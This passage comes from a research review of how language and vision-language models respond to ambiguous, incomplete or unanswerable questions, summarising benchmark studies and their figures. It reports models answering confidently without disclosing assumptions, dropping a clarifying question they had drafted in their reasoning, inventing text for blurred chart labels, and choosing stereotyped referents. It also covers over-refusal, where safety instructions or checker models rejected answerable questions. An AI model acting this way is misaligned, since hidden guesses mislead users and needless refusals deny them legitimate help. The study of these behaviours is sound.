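Huang and colleagues built CRITIC-math, a benchmark of text-only problems. They define a problem as information-complete if its goal is clear and its premises allow only one answer. (They mistakenly call this property "injective", which means that different inputs give different outputs.) In the terms used here, a problem with a clear goal is complete if f gives the same y for every value of z that the premises leave open.

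A problem can fail this definition by lacking either a premise or a goal. "A bicycle is traveling. What is the bicycle's speed expressed in inches per second?" lacks a premise. "A bicycle is traveling at 20 feet per minute" gives all the facts but no goal, so the hidden variable is the question itself. The user might want to know how long the bicycle takes to travel a mile (264 minutes) or how far it goes in an hour (1,200 feet).

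Huang and colleagues made 1,311 incomplete test problems by deleting a premise or the goal from complete problems. They gave these to five reasoning models, which write out their working before they reply. When the prompt contained only the problem, the models asked for a missing premise in 19% to 34% of cases, depending on the model and the source of the problems. When the prompt also told them to ask if they needed information, they did so in 44% to 56% of cases. They seldom asked about complete problems.

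Some defaults that go unstated in the reply are stated in the model's reasoning. The researchers could read the reasoning of two of the models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-Plus. When these models failed to ask about a missing premise, their reasoning included attempts to fill the gap in 74% to 81% of cases, for instance by trying out assumptions. In 19% to 28%, it included recognition that the model ought to ask. In one example, the reasoning contained a warning that answering without asking might give a wrong answer, along with a draft question, but the reply gave a definite value and left the question out.

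Like the image tests, the benchmark is limited because it counts a response as a success only if the model asks a question. It would record a failure to ask both when Qwen3 wrote "assume the room is square" and when Claude 3.7 silently changed the question.

Li, Wu and Chang (2026) come closer to separating the two in *ClarEval*. They tested eleven coding models, again without images, on programming tasks with information removed or replaced by vague words. Among the failures, they distinguished "assumptive generation", or silent failure, from "hallucinated constraints". In a silent failure, the model ignores the ambiguity and writes code for the most likely reading, such as taking "clean up" to mean deleting rows with missing values. A hallucinated constraint is a condition the model makes up, and their example is "I will assume the data is sorted."

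That example is a stated assumption. Li, Wu and Chang rightly object that it bypasses the user, but a programmer who reads it can reply that the data isn't sorted. "Hallucinated" would fit better if the model had written that the data was sorted when nobody had said so.

In one of their silent failures, the model also partly disclosed its assumption. When asked to "organize" a list by ID, CodeLlama-70B described its code as sorting the list in ascending order. The user can see the order, but not that the model had to choose it. GPT-5 Coder asked whether "organize" meant sorting and, if so, in which direction.

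Li, Wu and Chang say silent failure is the most common kind when the model has only one turn, but they give no counts for either kind. They do measure how often the model's choices match what the user wanted when it doesn't ask. GPT-4o's code passed the tests for 89% of tasks with the missing details restored and for 9% without them. The 9% understates how often users would be satisfied, because the tests accept only the original requirement. If the original task required descending order, a program that sorts in ascending order fails, even if many users would have been happy with it.

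### How often models state their assumptions

No study appears to have counted phrases such as "for simplicity, assume" in VLMs' answers to questions about images, so their frequency is unknown.

The nearest count of stated assumptions comes from text questions. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, removed the main reference from 142 factual questions. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five open models asked for clarification or declined to answer in about a third of cases. Of their 471 answers, only 27 (5.7%) first stated an assumed reference or noted the missing context. The count came from a search for set phrases, so it may have missed assumptions worded in unusual ways.

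Many of the answers were wrong, and most of the wrong ones contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". Sadi and colleagues found hedges in 27% of the wrong answers to the incomplete questions and 22% of the wrong answers to the complete ones, a difference that could be due to chance. A hedge also wouldn't replace a stated assumption. A user who reads "I think it was the Apache" learns that the answer is uncertain, but not that it assumes the question is about Geronimo.

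Longer replies may contain more stated assumptions. When Wen and colleagues removed all the important details from their research questions, the share of runs with a stated assumption ranged from 6% to 51%, depending on the agent and the set of questions. Their classifier counted assumptions in the agent's working as well as in the finished report, so users may never have seen some of them.

Other studies don't separate stated assumptions from plain answers. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that 80% to 95% of models' replies to text questions contained an answer but no refusal or clarifying question. That group would include both "6 cm²" and "assuming a 3 cm side, 6 cm²".

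## How often models answer ambiguous questions outright

If a photo shows three buses and the user asks, "What color is the bus?", a model without special instructions will usually describe one of them. In *RACQUET*, Testoni, Plank and Fernández (2025) measured this with 500 questions about 373 everyday photos. Each question refers to one object in a photo that shows several candidates of that kind. They skipped questions with the same answer for every candidate and photos with more than ten candidates, and avoided photos where one candidate was much larger than the rest.

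They sorted the replies into three classes:

| Class | Example | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | "Which bus?", or a list giving the colour of each | That there are several buses |
| Implicit | "The bus in the middle is blue." | Which bus the model chose, with a hint that there are others |
| High risk | "The bus is red." | Neither |

A high-risk reply is a silent default. An implicit reply is close to a stated assumption, but it doesn't show that the question was ambiguous.

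Testoni and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several open ones, all from 2024 or earlier. Llama 3 70B, a text-only model, classified the replies and agreed almost perfectly with two people on a sample of 50.

GPT-4o had the highest share of explicit replies, at 43.3%. The LLaVA models and Qwen-VL-Chat gave high-risk replies more than 79% of the time. Molmo 7B-D, a small open model, had the lowest share of high-risk replies, at 17.1%. The models never asked a clarifying question, and all their explicit replies were lists.

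Four volunteers also answered 25 of the questions each, and 91 of their 100 replies were explicit, split about evenly between clarifying questions and lists. They answered clear questions directly, so they weren't just asking every time. The 91% may be higher than in ordinary conversation, because the instructions warned that some questions might be hard to understand without more context. But the gap between 91% and 43.3% is so large that the warning probably doesn't fully explain it.

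When GPT-4o, LLaVA-34B and Molmo 7B-D described a single thing, they chose the largest or the most central candidate in 76% to 78% of cases, compared with the 45% to 52% expected from picking at random. This is a sensible way to guess, since a user may well mean the most prominent bus, but the volunteers seldom guessed when they looked at the same kind of photo.

Those results come from replies generated by always choosing the most probable next token. When Testoni and colleagues instead sampled ten replies to each question, the explicit share was 48.8% for GPT-4o and 51.0% for Molmo 7B-D. A user who repeats a question could therefore get a list on one attempt and a single colour on the next.

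Models' responses also depend on the photo and the noun in the question. Testoni and colleagues generated 45 images, each showing two people of similar size and equally far from the centre, and asked, "What is the person wearing?" GPT-4o and Molmo described both people in all but one case. On 20 real photos arranged the same way, GPT-4o always described both people.

Testoni and colleagues attribute this to the balanced layout. The word "person" may also have contributed. In the main set, GPT-4o and Molmo gave explicit replies to most questions about "the person", but did so only about half as often when questions used "the woman" or "the kid".

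Asking the models to explain their reasoning step by step did not increase the share of explicit final answers, which was at most 16.1%. In GPT-4o's case, 69% of replies mentioned several candidates somewhere in the steps, so a user would often have had to read the whole reply to learn about the other candidates. Adding "Let me know if you need further information to answer the question" increased the explicit share for GPT-4o and LLaVA, but mostly because they listed several candidates more often. They still rarely asked a question.

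### When the question invites a stereotype

Testoni and colleagues used the 45 generated images for a second test, with 240 questions such as "What is the assertive person wearing?" The two people in each image differ in gender, ethnicity or disability, and wear T-shirts of different colours. The image doesn't show which one is assertive, so a good reply would describe both or say that the question can't be answered from the image.

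GPT-4o and Molmo described both people almost every time when the question just said "the person", but usually described only one when the adjective was added. LLaVA-34B rarely gave an explicit reply in either case. All three models mostly chose the person who fits the stereotype, for example the man as the assertive one, except that Molmo's choices were nearly balanced on the gender images.

The stereotypes come from earlier research, and they vary between cultures. Testoni and colleagues also didn't ask people these questions, and people might have guessed in the same direction. But the images were the same as for the plain question, so the comparison still shows that adding an adjective the image couldn't support made two of the models stop listing both people.

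The bias can be hard to see in the reply. "A blue T-shirt" accurately describes what one person is wearing, but it doesn't show that the model took the man to be the assertive one.

### Recognising ambiguity when asked about it

A model that answers outright may have failed to detect the ambiguity, or it may have detected it and answered anyway. Chen and colleagues tested detection directly. Their dataset, VQ-FocusAmbiguity, has 5,500 questions, of which 2,437 are ambiguous about which part of the image they refer to. Annotators marked every region each question could refer to, for a total of 12,880 regions. The ambiguous questions have a median of three regions each.

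The researchers gave four models a definition of this kind of ambiguity and told them to label each question "ambiguous" or "unambiguous". They tried five prompts, some with worked examples or instructions to reason in steps. These are the ranges across the five:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Questions labelled ambiguous (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.0–69.6 | 45–74 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 53.6–65.5 | 59–88 |
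| Molmo-7B | 38.5–56.9 | 48–100 |
| InternVL2-76B | 52.4–56.7 | 28–37 |

Labelling every question "unambiguous" would score about 56%, so InternVL2 did no better than a model that ignored the image. Molmo had the opposite problem, and with two of the prompts it labelled nearly every question ambiguous. These models are old, and newer ones may do better.

GPT-4o's best result implies that it caught somewhat more than three quarters of the ambiguous questions and wrongly flagged about a third of the clear ones. It did worst on a set made up entirely of clear questions, such as "What is this?", about photos with one obvious foreground object. If it had asked for clarification whenever it detected ambiguity, it would have asked many needless questions.

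The problem would be worse in ordinary use, because this kind of ambiguity seems fairly rare. Chen and colleagues labelled 4,440 questions from two older collections, one written by crowd workers and the other spoken by blind people. Only 165 (3.7%) were ambiguous about which region they referred to. If GPT-4o made errors at the same rates on those questions, only about one in twelve of the questions it flagged as ambiguous would be ambiguous. Its false-alarm rate on them may be lower, since the single-object photos lowered its score.

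The 3.7% doesn't include the other sources of ambiguity, such as blurred labels.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether systems could mark all the regions a question might refer to. The best combination, Molmo with a separate tool for outlining objects, reached an average precision of about 24 out of 100. Another system, GLaMM, can mark several regions but always marked just one.

### What vague questions cost on real forums

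Most questions people post online are messier than test questions about two identical mugs. For *What Users Leave Unsaid*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) started with 86,052 questions and images from Korean websites and kept 653. In one, a user shows a ceiling fitting and asks how to remove "this" now that the hook is off. In another, a user shows three baby dragons from a video game and asks whether there are more.

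Choi and colleagues tested 45 VLMs on the questions as posted. They turned each question's accepted or popular answer into a checklist of one to five points, and GPT-5 Mini judged how many points a reply met. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 48.5% and GPT-5 scored 48.0%, though both models have since been superseded. The researchers had removed questions that three earlier models answered well, so these scores are lower than they would be on typical forum questions.

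They then rewrote every question to spell out what the user had left unsaid, and tested six models on the new versions. The baby-dragon question, for instance, now named the game and the quest. Scores rose by 8 to 22 percentage points:

| Model | As posted (%) | Rewritten (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.0 | 57.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.5 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 45.2 | 53.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 21.2 | 43.0 |

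These gains measure how much underspecified questions reduce correct answers, not how often the models asked for the missing details. A model that replied "Which game is this?" would meet none of the checklist's points and score zero, even if that was the most useful reply.

Only part of the gain comes from removing ambiguity as defined here. The rewritten questions also described things already visible in the image, such as a white ring-shaped hanger on a ceiling. A person who recognised the hanger, or the game, would not need these descriptions. GPT-5.1 wrote the new versions, using web search to check names, and people corrected them, so some questions identified things the model would otherwise have had to recognise itself.

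Web search helped less than rewriting the questions to be clearer. GPT-5 scored 55.6% on the original questions with search and 57.6% on the rewritten ones without it. Choi and colleagues point out that "How do I do this?" contains nothing to search for until the model works out what "this" is.

The gains were smaller in an English pilot with 100 questions from Stack Exchange sites. Four models improved by 3.2 to 6.6 points. GPT-5 Nano, which had gained the most in Korean, gained the least. Choi and colleagues attribute the difference largely to Korean cultural knowledge that the models lacked, so the 22-point figure is a poor guide to how much vagueness lowers scores in other languages.

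### Blurred labels in scientific figures

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest closed models in these tests, behaved very differently when the evidence was missing. Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026) tested eight models between March and May 2026 on SciFigBench, a set of 250 charts from research papers, in *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*

In 228 cases, researchers blurred a piece of text that couldn't be worked out from the rest of the chart, then asked about it without mentioning the blur. When the category label "Academic Funding" was blurred in one chart, GPT-5.2 answered "Customer Support", which appears nowhere in the chart.

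GPT-4o judged whether each reply noted that something was unreadable and, separately, whether it gave a specific answer. A reply such as "The label is blurred, but it looks like Customer Support" does both.

GPT-5.2 mentioned the blur in 8% of cases and gave a specific answer in 96%, so at least 4% of its replies did both, and at most 4% mentioned the blur without guessing. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned the blur in 71% of cases. It may also have guessed in some of those replies, so its 71% should be compared with GPT-5.2's 8%.

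Guessing was seldom successful. Across the models, only 5% to 14% of the made-up answers were right.

Skill at reading charts didn't predict this behaviour well. Oamen and colleagues also had each model describe the intact charts, and GPT-5.2 scored slightly higher than Gemini:

| Model | Description score (0–100) | Admitted the blur (%) | Score on unanswerable questions (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
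| GPT-5.2 | 91.6 | 8 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.2 | 71 | 0.95 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81.4 | 19 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 80.8 | 15 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 78.9 | 7 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 74.4 | 7 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 69.1 | 8 | 0.93 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 62.2 | 5 | 0.56 |

The last column shows scores on questions about information the chart never contained, such as the statistical significance of a difference between two bars. A model got 1 for clearly saying the information wasn't there and 0 for making it up. Most models did very well, including Gemma, which had acknowledged the blur only 8% of the time.

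However, the prompt for the unanswerable questions told the models to say so clearly if something wasn't in the figure, while the prompt for the blur questions didn't. The tasks also differed, since a missing significance test is easier to notice than a smudged label in the expected place. The comparison shows that most of these models can decline to answer, but not how much the instruction helped.

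GPT-5.2 mentioned that something was unreadable in 23% of its open-ended descriptions of the blurred charts, more often than when it was asked about the label directly. Oamen and colleagues suggest that a direct question pushes the model towards a definite answer. Gemini, however, mentioned unreadable content more often when asked directly (71%) than in its descriptions (59%).

Some guesses about blurred text are reasonable. In another 215 cases, Oamen and colleagues blurred something that a reader could infer from the rest of the chart, such as a missing number on an evenly spaced axis. When the models answered in these cases, Gemini was right 66% of the time and GPT-5.2 59%. Models should work out the answer here, and one that declined to answer whenever something was blurred would be less useful.

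### Questions with extra or false details

A question can also be hard to interpret because it contains too much information. In *Evaluating VQA in Vision Language Models using Cooperative Principles*, Shah, Balaji and colleagues (2026) had VLMs add a detail, such as an object's colour or position, to each of nearly a thousand questions from a standard dataset. They treat these additions as breaches of Grice's maxims.

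The four models tested, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and LLaVA-7B, are now old. The first set of added details was meant to leave the right answer unchanged, and people checked that it did. Even so, accuracy on yes-or-no and counting questions fell by an average of 4.8% for Claude and 13.3% for LLaVA, relative to the original questions. Of the four models that wrote the details, only one produced a statistically significant drop for Claude.

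In a second set, the models that added the details couldn't see the image, so many of the details were irrelevant or false. GPT-4o kept its original answer in only about 43% of cases, compared with more than 60% for the other three. When people answered "yes" to one of these questions, the models agreed in only 45% to 63% of cases. People seem to have overlooked a wrong detail when the main point was clear. For example, if someone asks whether there is a dog beside the red car and the car is orange, "yes" is usually the helpful answer.

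The study can't show how often the models would have asked about a confusing detail, because the prompt called for one-word answers where possible and no explanations. It does show that adding a detail often changed the models' answers, even if that detail shouldn't have mattered.

### Differences between models and kinds of ambiguity

In tests where several things fit the question, models almost never ask unprompted which one the user means. GPT-4o and its contemporaries never did so in Testoni and colleagues' main test. *AmbiSteer* (Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026) found that three newer open models almost never asked unprompted either, although they listed several readings more often on AQuA.

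How often models list several candidates varies much more. GPT-4o did so in 43.3% of replies to Testoni and colleagues' questions, but the newer GPT-5 almost never did when Jang and Kim tested it. OpenAI's models are unlikely to have become that much worse, so the tests probably differ in some way that matters. The difference may be in the wording, since Jang and Kim's questions use phrases like "this plate", as if the user were pointing at it, while the earlier ones use phrases like "the bus". Nobody appears to have checked this by running both sets of questions on the same model.

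Larger models are not reliably better at acknowledging blur. The largest Qwen3-VL model that Oamen and colleagues tested acknowledged it in 15% of cases and the smallest in 7%, but GPT-5.2 did so in only 8%. The 63-point gap between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is far larger than any difference in their ability to read charts. It presumably reflects how the two companies trained their models to respond, though the test can't establish that.

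No comparable results have turned up for the frontier models released in the second half of 2026. Some recent benchmarks test fairly new models but don't let them ask for clarification. *LaViSA* (2026), for example, gives GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro an ambiguous sentence, an image that clarifies it, and two or three interpretations to choose from.

The results also depend on the kind of ambiguity, although no single study has compared many kinds under the same conditions. GPT-4o often described both people when two were side by side, but it rarely pointed out that a worksheet problem was missing a condition. Other kinds have had less attention. *TRIAD* (2026) lists six ways an image can be ambiguous, including a still photo that doesn't show which way something is moving. If a user sends a photo of a man at a half-open door and asks, "Is he coming in or going out?", a model that checks for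 several referents would find nothing to ask about, because there is only one man and one door.

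## What models do when told to ask or defer

The simplest way to stop a model from guessing is to tell it not to, and developers can do this more or less forcefully. For the photo of three pill bottles, they could add any of these lines to the prompt:

| Instruction | Example | What the model still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| An "unknown" option | "Answer ibuprofen, amoxicillin, metformin or unknown." | Whether the photo and question settle the answer |
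| Permission to ask | "You may ask a question if you need to." | Whether to ask, and what |
| A conditional order | "If the question is ambiguous, ask what the user means." | Whether the question is ambiguous |
| An order to ask every time | "Always ask a question before answering." | Only what to ask |

Telling a model to ask for clarification only when a question is ambiguous is closest to what most users would want, but it works only if the model can tell ambiguous questions from clear ones. Researchers can check whether it can only by including clear questions in the test, and several of the best-known tests have none.

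### An "unknown" option

Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, asked seven open VLMs whether a given object was in a photo, and let them answer "yes", "no" or "unknown". They also repeated the questions with the photo removed, with 75% of it blacked out, or with heavy noise mixed in. These are the percentages of "unknown" answers:

| Model | Normal photo | No photo | 75% black | Heavy noise |
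|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 1 | 0 | 5 | 81 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3 | 0 | 9 | 78 |
| Molmo-7B | 1 | 0 | 2 | 16 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With no photo, "unknown" is the only justified answer, yet six of the seven models chose it less than 0.5% of the time. The blacked-out photos are a weaker test because they often still showed enough to answer the question. On the standard POPE questions, the models were right 76% to 81% of the time with 75% of the photo blacked out and only "yes" and "no" as options.

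The results under heavy noise look better for two of the models. When they had to answer "yes" or "no" about noisy photos, Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma had the lowest accuracy, at 60% and 54%, so "unknown" was often a sensible choice for them. Without a photo, their accuracy was also close to the 50% expected from guessing, at 50% and 57%, but they almost never chose "unknown". Visible damage to a photo seems to trigger "unknown" in these models more readily than a missing photo does.

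### The option of asking for a better view

A user who gets the answer "unknown" learns that something is wrong but not how to fix it. *ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave 22 models the more useful option of suggesting a fix. In a typical item, blocks hide an object and the model is asked to identify it. The menu of answers lists four possible objects, "I do not know", and suggestions such as moving the blocks. If the model picks a valid suggestion, it gets a new image that may show more of the object. Picking a wrong object or "I do not know" ends the attempt as a failure.

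Other items use poor-quality photos, unfinished sketches, tight crops and unhelpful camera angles. De Min and colleagues removed items that the models often got right from the first image, which left 7,557 of 17,909.

The models answered correctly about 17.5% of the time on average, compared with 79.8% when they got a clear image at the start. For objects hidden behind blocks, the average was 8.2%, compared with 98.3% with a clear image. GPT-5.2, the newest of OpenAI's models in the test, got none of the hidden objects right and almost never asked anyone to move the blocks.

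Some small models seemed to do better. InternVL3-1B answered correctly in 27.1% of cases and the larger InternVL3-8B in 12.7%, largely because the smaller model chose suggestions more often. To test whether models chose suggestions because they were useful, the researchers replaced the valid ones with useless ones, such as rewinding the video when the image was a sketch. InternVL3-8B then chose suggestions 90% less often. InternVL3-1B kept choosing them, and one version of LLaVA-NeXT chose them more often than before (49% of the time, up from 37%), so these two models were mostly avoiding the answer "I do not know".

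Hints had a similar drawback. Telling the models that moving the blocks might reveal the object, or giving an equivalent hint for other items, raised the average number of suggestions per item by 1.9. Accuracy rose by only 8.3 points, to 25.8%, which is no better than picking options at random. In 16% of cases, the models kept choosing suggestions until they ran out of attempts. Including the conversation history in the prompt also raised the number of suggestions per item, from 0.5 to 1.8, but lowered accuracy by 7 points.

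De Min and colleagues also tested 17 of the open models without a menu. Only 0.9% to 10.7% of their replies contained a valid suggestion. This share rose when the models were told that, if they couldn't answer, they should say what the user could do to help. Gains were largest for poor-quality photos and unfinished sketches, where it is fairly obvious what to ask for.

Training worked better than hints. De Min and colleagues trained two small models with reinforcement learning, using only sketches and cropped photos. A right answer earned a reward of 1, a valid suggestion earned 0.5, 0.75 or 1 depending on the run, and a wrong answer or "I do not know" earned 0.

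This is the earlier rule for asking or answering, except that the reward for a suggestion replaces 1 − c. At a reward of 0.75, a suggestion has a higher expected reward than an answer whenever the chance of answering correctly is below 75%. Qwen2.5-VL-3B trained this way improved from 11.0% to 38.6%, and it also improved on kinds of items it had not seen in training.

At a reward of 1, answering never earns a higher reward than making a suggestion. The same model then averaged 15.1 suggestions per item and rarely gave a right answer. The other model, LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral, did better at that reward, improving from 4.5% to 40.7%. Both models still scored far below the 75% to 81% they reached on clear images.

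### Flawed requests in *Hidden in Plain Sight*

The most detailed comparison of instructions comes from Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*. They built RUMS, a set of 654 images paired with instructions that look reasonable but don't fit the image:

| Flaw | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing object | 142 | Wash the frying pan on the front burner, when there is no pan |
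| Referential ambiguity | 82 | Turn off the computer and put it away, when there are two laptops |
| Contradiction | 272 | Find a lipstick's brand, when the page title and the product photo disagree |
| Infeasible goal | 158 | Clean a marble statue safely, using only vinegar and steel wool |

The ambiguous items used photos with two to four objects of the same kind, none of them twice as large as another. Another model, o1-mini, judged whether each reply showed awareness of the flaw. For ambiguous items, it was told to accept either a clarifying question or instructions covering every candidate object.

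The researchers tested nine models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. These are the two models' success rates across all four kinds of flaw:

| Condition | o3 (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 31.49 | 35.37 |
| Direct yes-or-no question about the flaw | 83.48 | 65.08 |
| Step-by-step prompt: reasoning | 27.98 | 40.89 |
| Step-by-step prompt: final answer | 13.45 | 17.74 |
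| Cautious persona | 46.32 | 50.60 |
| Permission to ask | 32.75 | 58.19 |
| Order to ask | 94.62 | 96.32 |

On the ambiguous items, asking the models directly whether the task had several possible referents raised o3's score from 37.80% to 97.56% and GPT-4o's from 37.03% to 95.12%. Yan and colleagues conclude that the models have the necessary skills but often fail to use them unless prompted.

That conclusion is probably right for many items, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. Guessing "yes" or "no" at random would score 50%. Because every item is flawed, the right answer is the same for every item of a given kind, so answering "yes" to every question about several referents would score 100% on the ambiguous items. In the test described earlier, Chen and colleagues mixed clear and ambiguous questions, and GPT-4o classified at most 69.6% of them correctly.

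GPT-4o's results on contradictions, the largest group, don't fit the conclusion either. It recognised 28.67% of them when asked directly, slightly fewer than the 32.35% it pointed out without being asked.

In another condition, the prompt told the models to think step by step and give their reasoning and final answer separately, and the judge scored each part. The flaw appeared in GPT-4o's reasoning 23 percentage points more often than in its answers, and in o3's reasoning about 15 points more often. At least some failures therefore happen after the model has detected the problem. The smaller open models showed almost no gap because the flaw rarely appeared in their reasoning.

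GPT-4o noted ambiguity less often with the step-by-step prompt than without it. Without the prompt, it noted the ambiguity in its replies to 37.03% of ambiguous items. With the prompt, it did so in its reasoning for 20.98% of them and in its final answer for 8.64%.

In one of the examples Yan and colleagues print, GPT-4o's reasoning refers to several laptops, and its answer tells the user to shut down "each laptop". The answer covers every laptop, so it counts as a success under their instructions to the judge, even though they present it as a case where the answer omits something in the reasoning. It would still be a bad answer if the user wanted to keep one of the laptops running.

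**A cautious persona.** Yan and colleagues also told the models to be careful assistants that put correctness above compliance and question the user's request if necessary. This raised the overall scores of o3 and GPT-4o by about 15 points each, but their scores on the ambiguous items fell, o3's by 1.21 points (one item) and GPT-4o's by 6.54. Eight of the nine models got worse on these items, and the other improved by one item. General caution seems to make models more likely to warn that a plan won't work, but no more likely to ask which laptop the user means.

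### Permission to ask and orders to ask

In the permission condition, the prompt allowed the model to ask a question if it needed more information, or to answer if it felt confident. GPT-4o asked in 52.37% of cases and o3 in 13.76%.

A relevant question counted as a success, as did an answer that pointed out the flaw. For GPT-4o, 97.36% of the questions and 15.21% of the direct answers succeeded. It answered directly in 47.32% of cases, so its combined score was

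0.5237 × 97.36% + 0.4732 × 15.21% ≈ 51.0% + 7.2% = 58.2%

The missing 0.3% is two replies that were neither a question nor an answer in the required format. Almost all of GPT-4o's success came from its questions. It presumably asked about many of the flaws it noticed, so its direct answers came mostly where it had missed the flaw. Their low score therefore doesn't mean that permission to ask made direct answers worse.

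Allowing o3 to ask clarifying questions raised its total score by only 1.26 points because it rarely asked any, although 98.88% of the questions it did ask were relevant.

Some of the smaller models responded very differently:

| Model | Asked when permitted (%) | Score without permission (%) | Score with permission (%) | Score when ordered to ask (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.13 | 7.49 | 80.25 | 66.87 |
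| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 58.25 | 22.47 | 53.36 | 62.90 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 64.06 | 10.24 | 25.24 | 49.71 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 15.74 | 16.66 | 11.50 | 46.85 |

Yan and colleagues write that every model benefited from permission to ask or defer, but Phi-3.5-Vision's score fell by about 5 points. They subtracted another model's baseline from Phi's score, which made the drop look like a gain. LLaVA-NeXT failed to follow the required format in about a third of its replies.

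InternVL2.5-8B improved more than any other model because it asked almost every time. Asking that often could reflect good judgement about flawed requests or a habit of asking whenever the prompt mentions questions. RUMS can't distinguish the two because all its requests are flawed.

When the prompt said "You must first ask the user a clarifying question", o3 and GPT-4o asked a relevant question more than 94% of the time. This shows that they can write suitable questions when they have to, but not whether they know when a question is needed, because RUMS doesn't penalize a model for always asking.

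Even as a measure of ability, the scores are probably too high. The judge's prompt contained the task and the model's question but no image. If the task is to turn off the computer, a model could easily come up with "Which computer do you mean?" without using the photo.

GPT-4o's results on contradictions also suggest lenient scoring. It scored 96.32%, so it failed about 24 of the 654 items. Even if all 24 were contradictions, it succeeded on 248 of the 272 contradictions, or 91%. Yet when asked directly, it recognised only 28.67% of the contradictions. The judge may have accepted a question about the brand, for example, without any sign that GPT-4o had noticed two conflicting brands.

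Yan and colleagues don't break down the scores by kind of flaw for models that were allowed or required to ask. Only 82 of the 654 items are ambiguous, so the effect of either instruction on those items could be quite different from these averages.

### Conditional orders

Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, tested a conditional order to abstain. They gave three open models 900 questions that the accompanying photos couldn't answer. The order told the models to refuse, and to explain why, if the image lacked enough evidence or the answer was uncertain. These are the percentages of questions on which the models abstained:

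| Model | No order | Order before the question | Order after the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9 | 40.9 | 33.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6 | 65.4 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7 | 65.0 | 79.9 |

The instruction to abstain helped all three models, but they still answered many questions they should have declined. Putting the instruction after the question made the InternVL models abstain less and the Qwen model abstain more, so no single position is best for every model.

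Some of the effect may come from mentioning refusal. Suresh and colleagues also told models to refuse harmful requests and answer the rest normally. None of the questions were harmful, yet InternVL3-2B abstained 13 percentage points more often when this instruction came before the question. A general instruction to refuse anything that "should not be answered" raised its abstention rate to 55.3%, compared with 40.9% for the instruction about missing evidence. The two larger models responded much less to the safety instruction, and both abstained more often with the instruction about missing evidence than with the general one.

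Models followed the instruction about evidence much less often when the question was vague. When the instruction came first, they abstained on 16% to 57% of questions with vague descriptions, compared with 67% to 89% of questions with false premises. Of the study's four categories, vague questions are the closest to ambiguity as this report defines it.

#### Training and changes to internal activations

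Suresh and colleagues compared these instructions with two ways of changing the model itself. The first was further training on 10,000 examples. They used supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example replies, and ORPO, which also trains it to prefer better replies over worse ones. Both methods raised abstention to between 84% and 95% without an instruction in the prompt. Depending on the model and the prompt, up to a third of the replies combined refusal with an attempt to answer.

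Other methods based on preferences between replies gave less consistent results. DPO, for example, raised InternVL3-8B's abstention rate by only 4.5 points, to 31.1%, but raised the Qwen model's from 34.7% to 88.7%.

The second approach changed the models' activations, the numbers a model computes while processing an input. The researchers took the average activations for questions that a model had declined and subtracted the average for those it had answered. Adding a fixed multiple of this difference to the model's activations on new questions raised its abstention rate by 1 to 15 percentage points, depending on the model and the prompt. Random changes of the same size didn't have this effect.

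Neither approach made the models refuse to describe a photo or clearly lowered their scores on a general exam. But the request was "Explain what is in the image", which few models would refuse. The study didn't include specific, answerable questions about the same photos, and a model that abstains 95% of the time might also abstain on many of those.

#### Tests with answerable questions

Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) included both answerable and unanswerable questions in *Knowing When Not to Answer*. One of their tests has 553 exam questions with images. They altered about half of these so that no single answer was justified, for instance by masking part of an image or removing a condition so that several answers fitted.

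They tried two versions of the prompt. One left the models free to abstain, and the other pressed them to do so and described consequences for wrong answers:

| Model | Abstained on unanswerable questions: free (%) | Pressed (%) | Accuracy on answerable questions: free (%) | Pressed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2 | 41.7 | 60.7 | 59.7 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9 | 37.2 | 68.3 | 61.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 4.0 | 18.2 | 50.0 | 47.3 |

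Allowing the three models to abstain made almost no difference, and they still answered at least 95% of the unanswerable questions. Pressing them to abstain worked much better and reduced accuracy only slightly, especially for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but all three still answered most of the questions they should have declined.

Madhusudhan and colleagues also had a second copy of each model check the first copy's answer and either approve it or abstain. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 in both roles and no added pressure, the system abstained on 82.9% of the unanswerable questions. But its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.7% to 38.2%, because the checker also rejected many correct answers.

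These two studies reward a model for abstaining, even when asking the user a question would be more helpful. Telling models to ask when a question is unclear has also had mixed results. Riedler and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL-8B asked for clarification on 44% of ambiguous questions when told to do so if the referent was unclear. In Cao and colleagues' test, a model that relied on prompting alone answered most ambiguous questions directly and occasionally just asked the user a version of their own question.

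### Ignored instructions and overapplied ones

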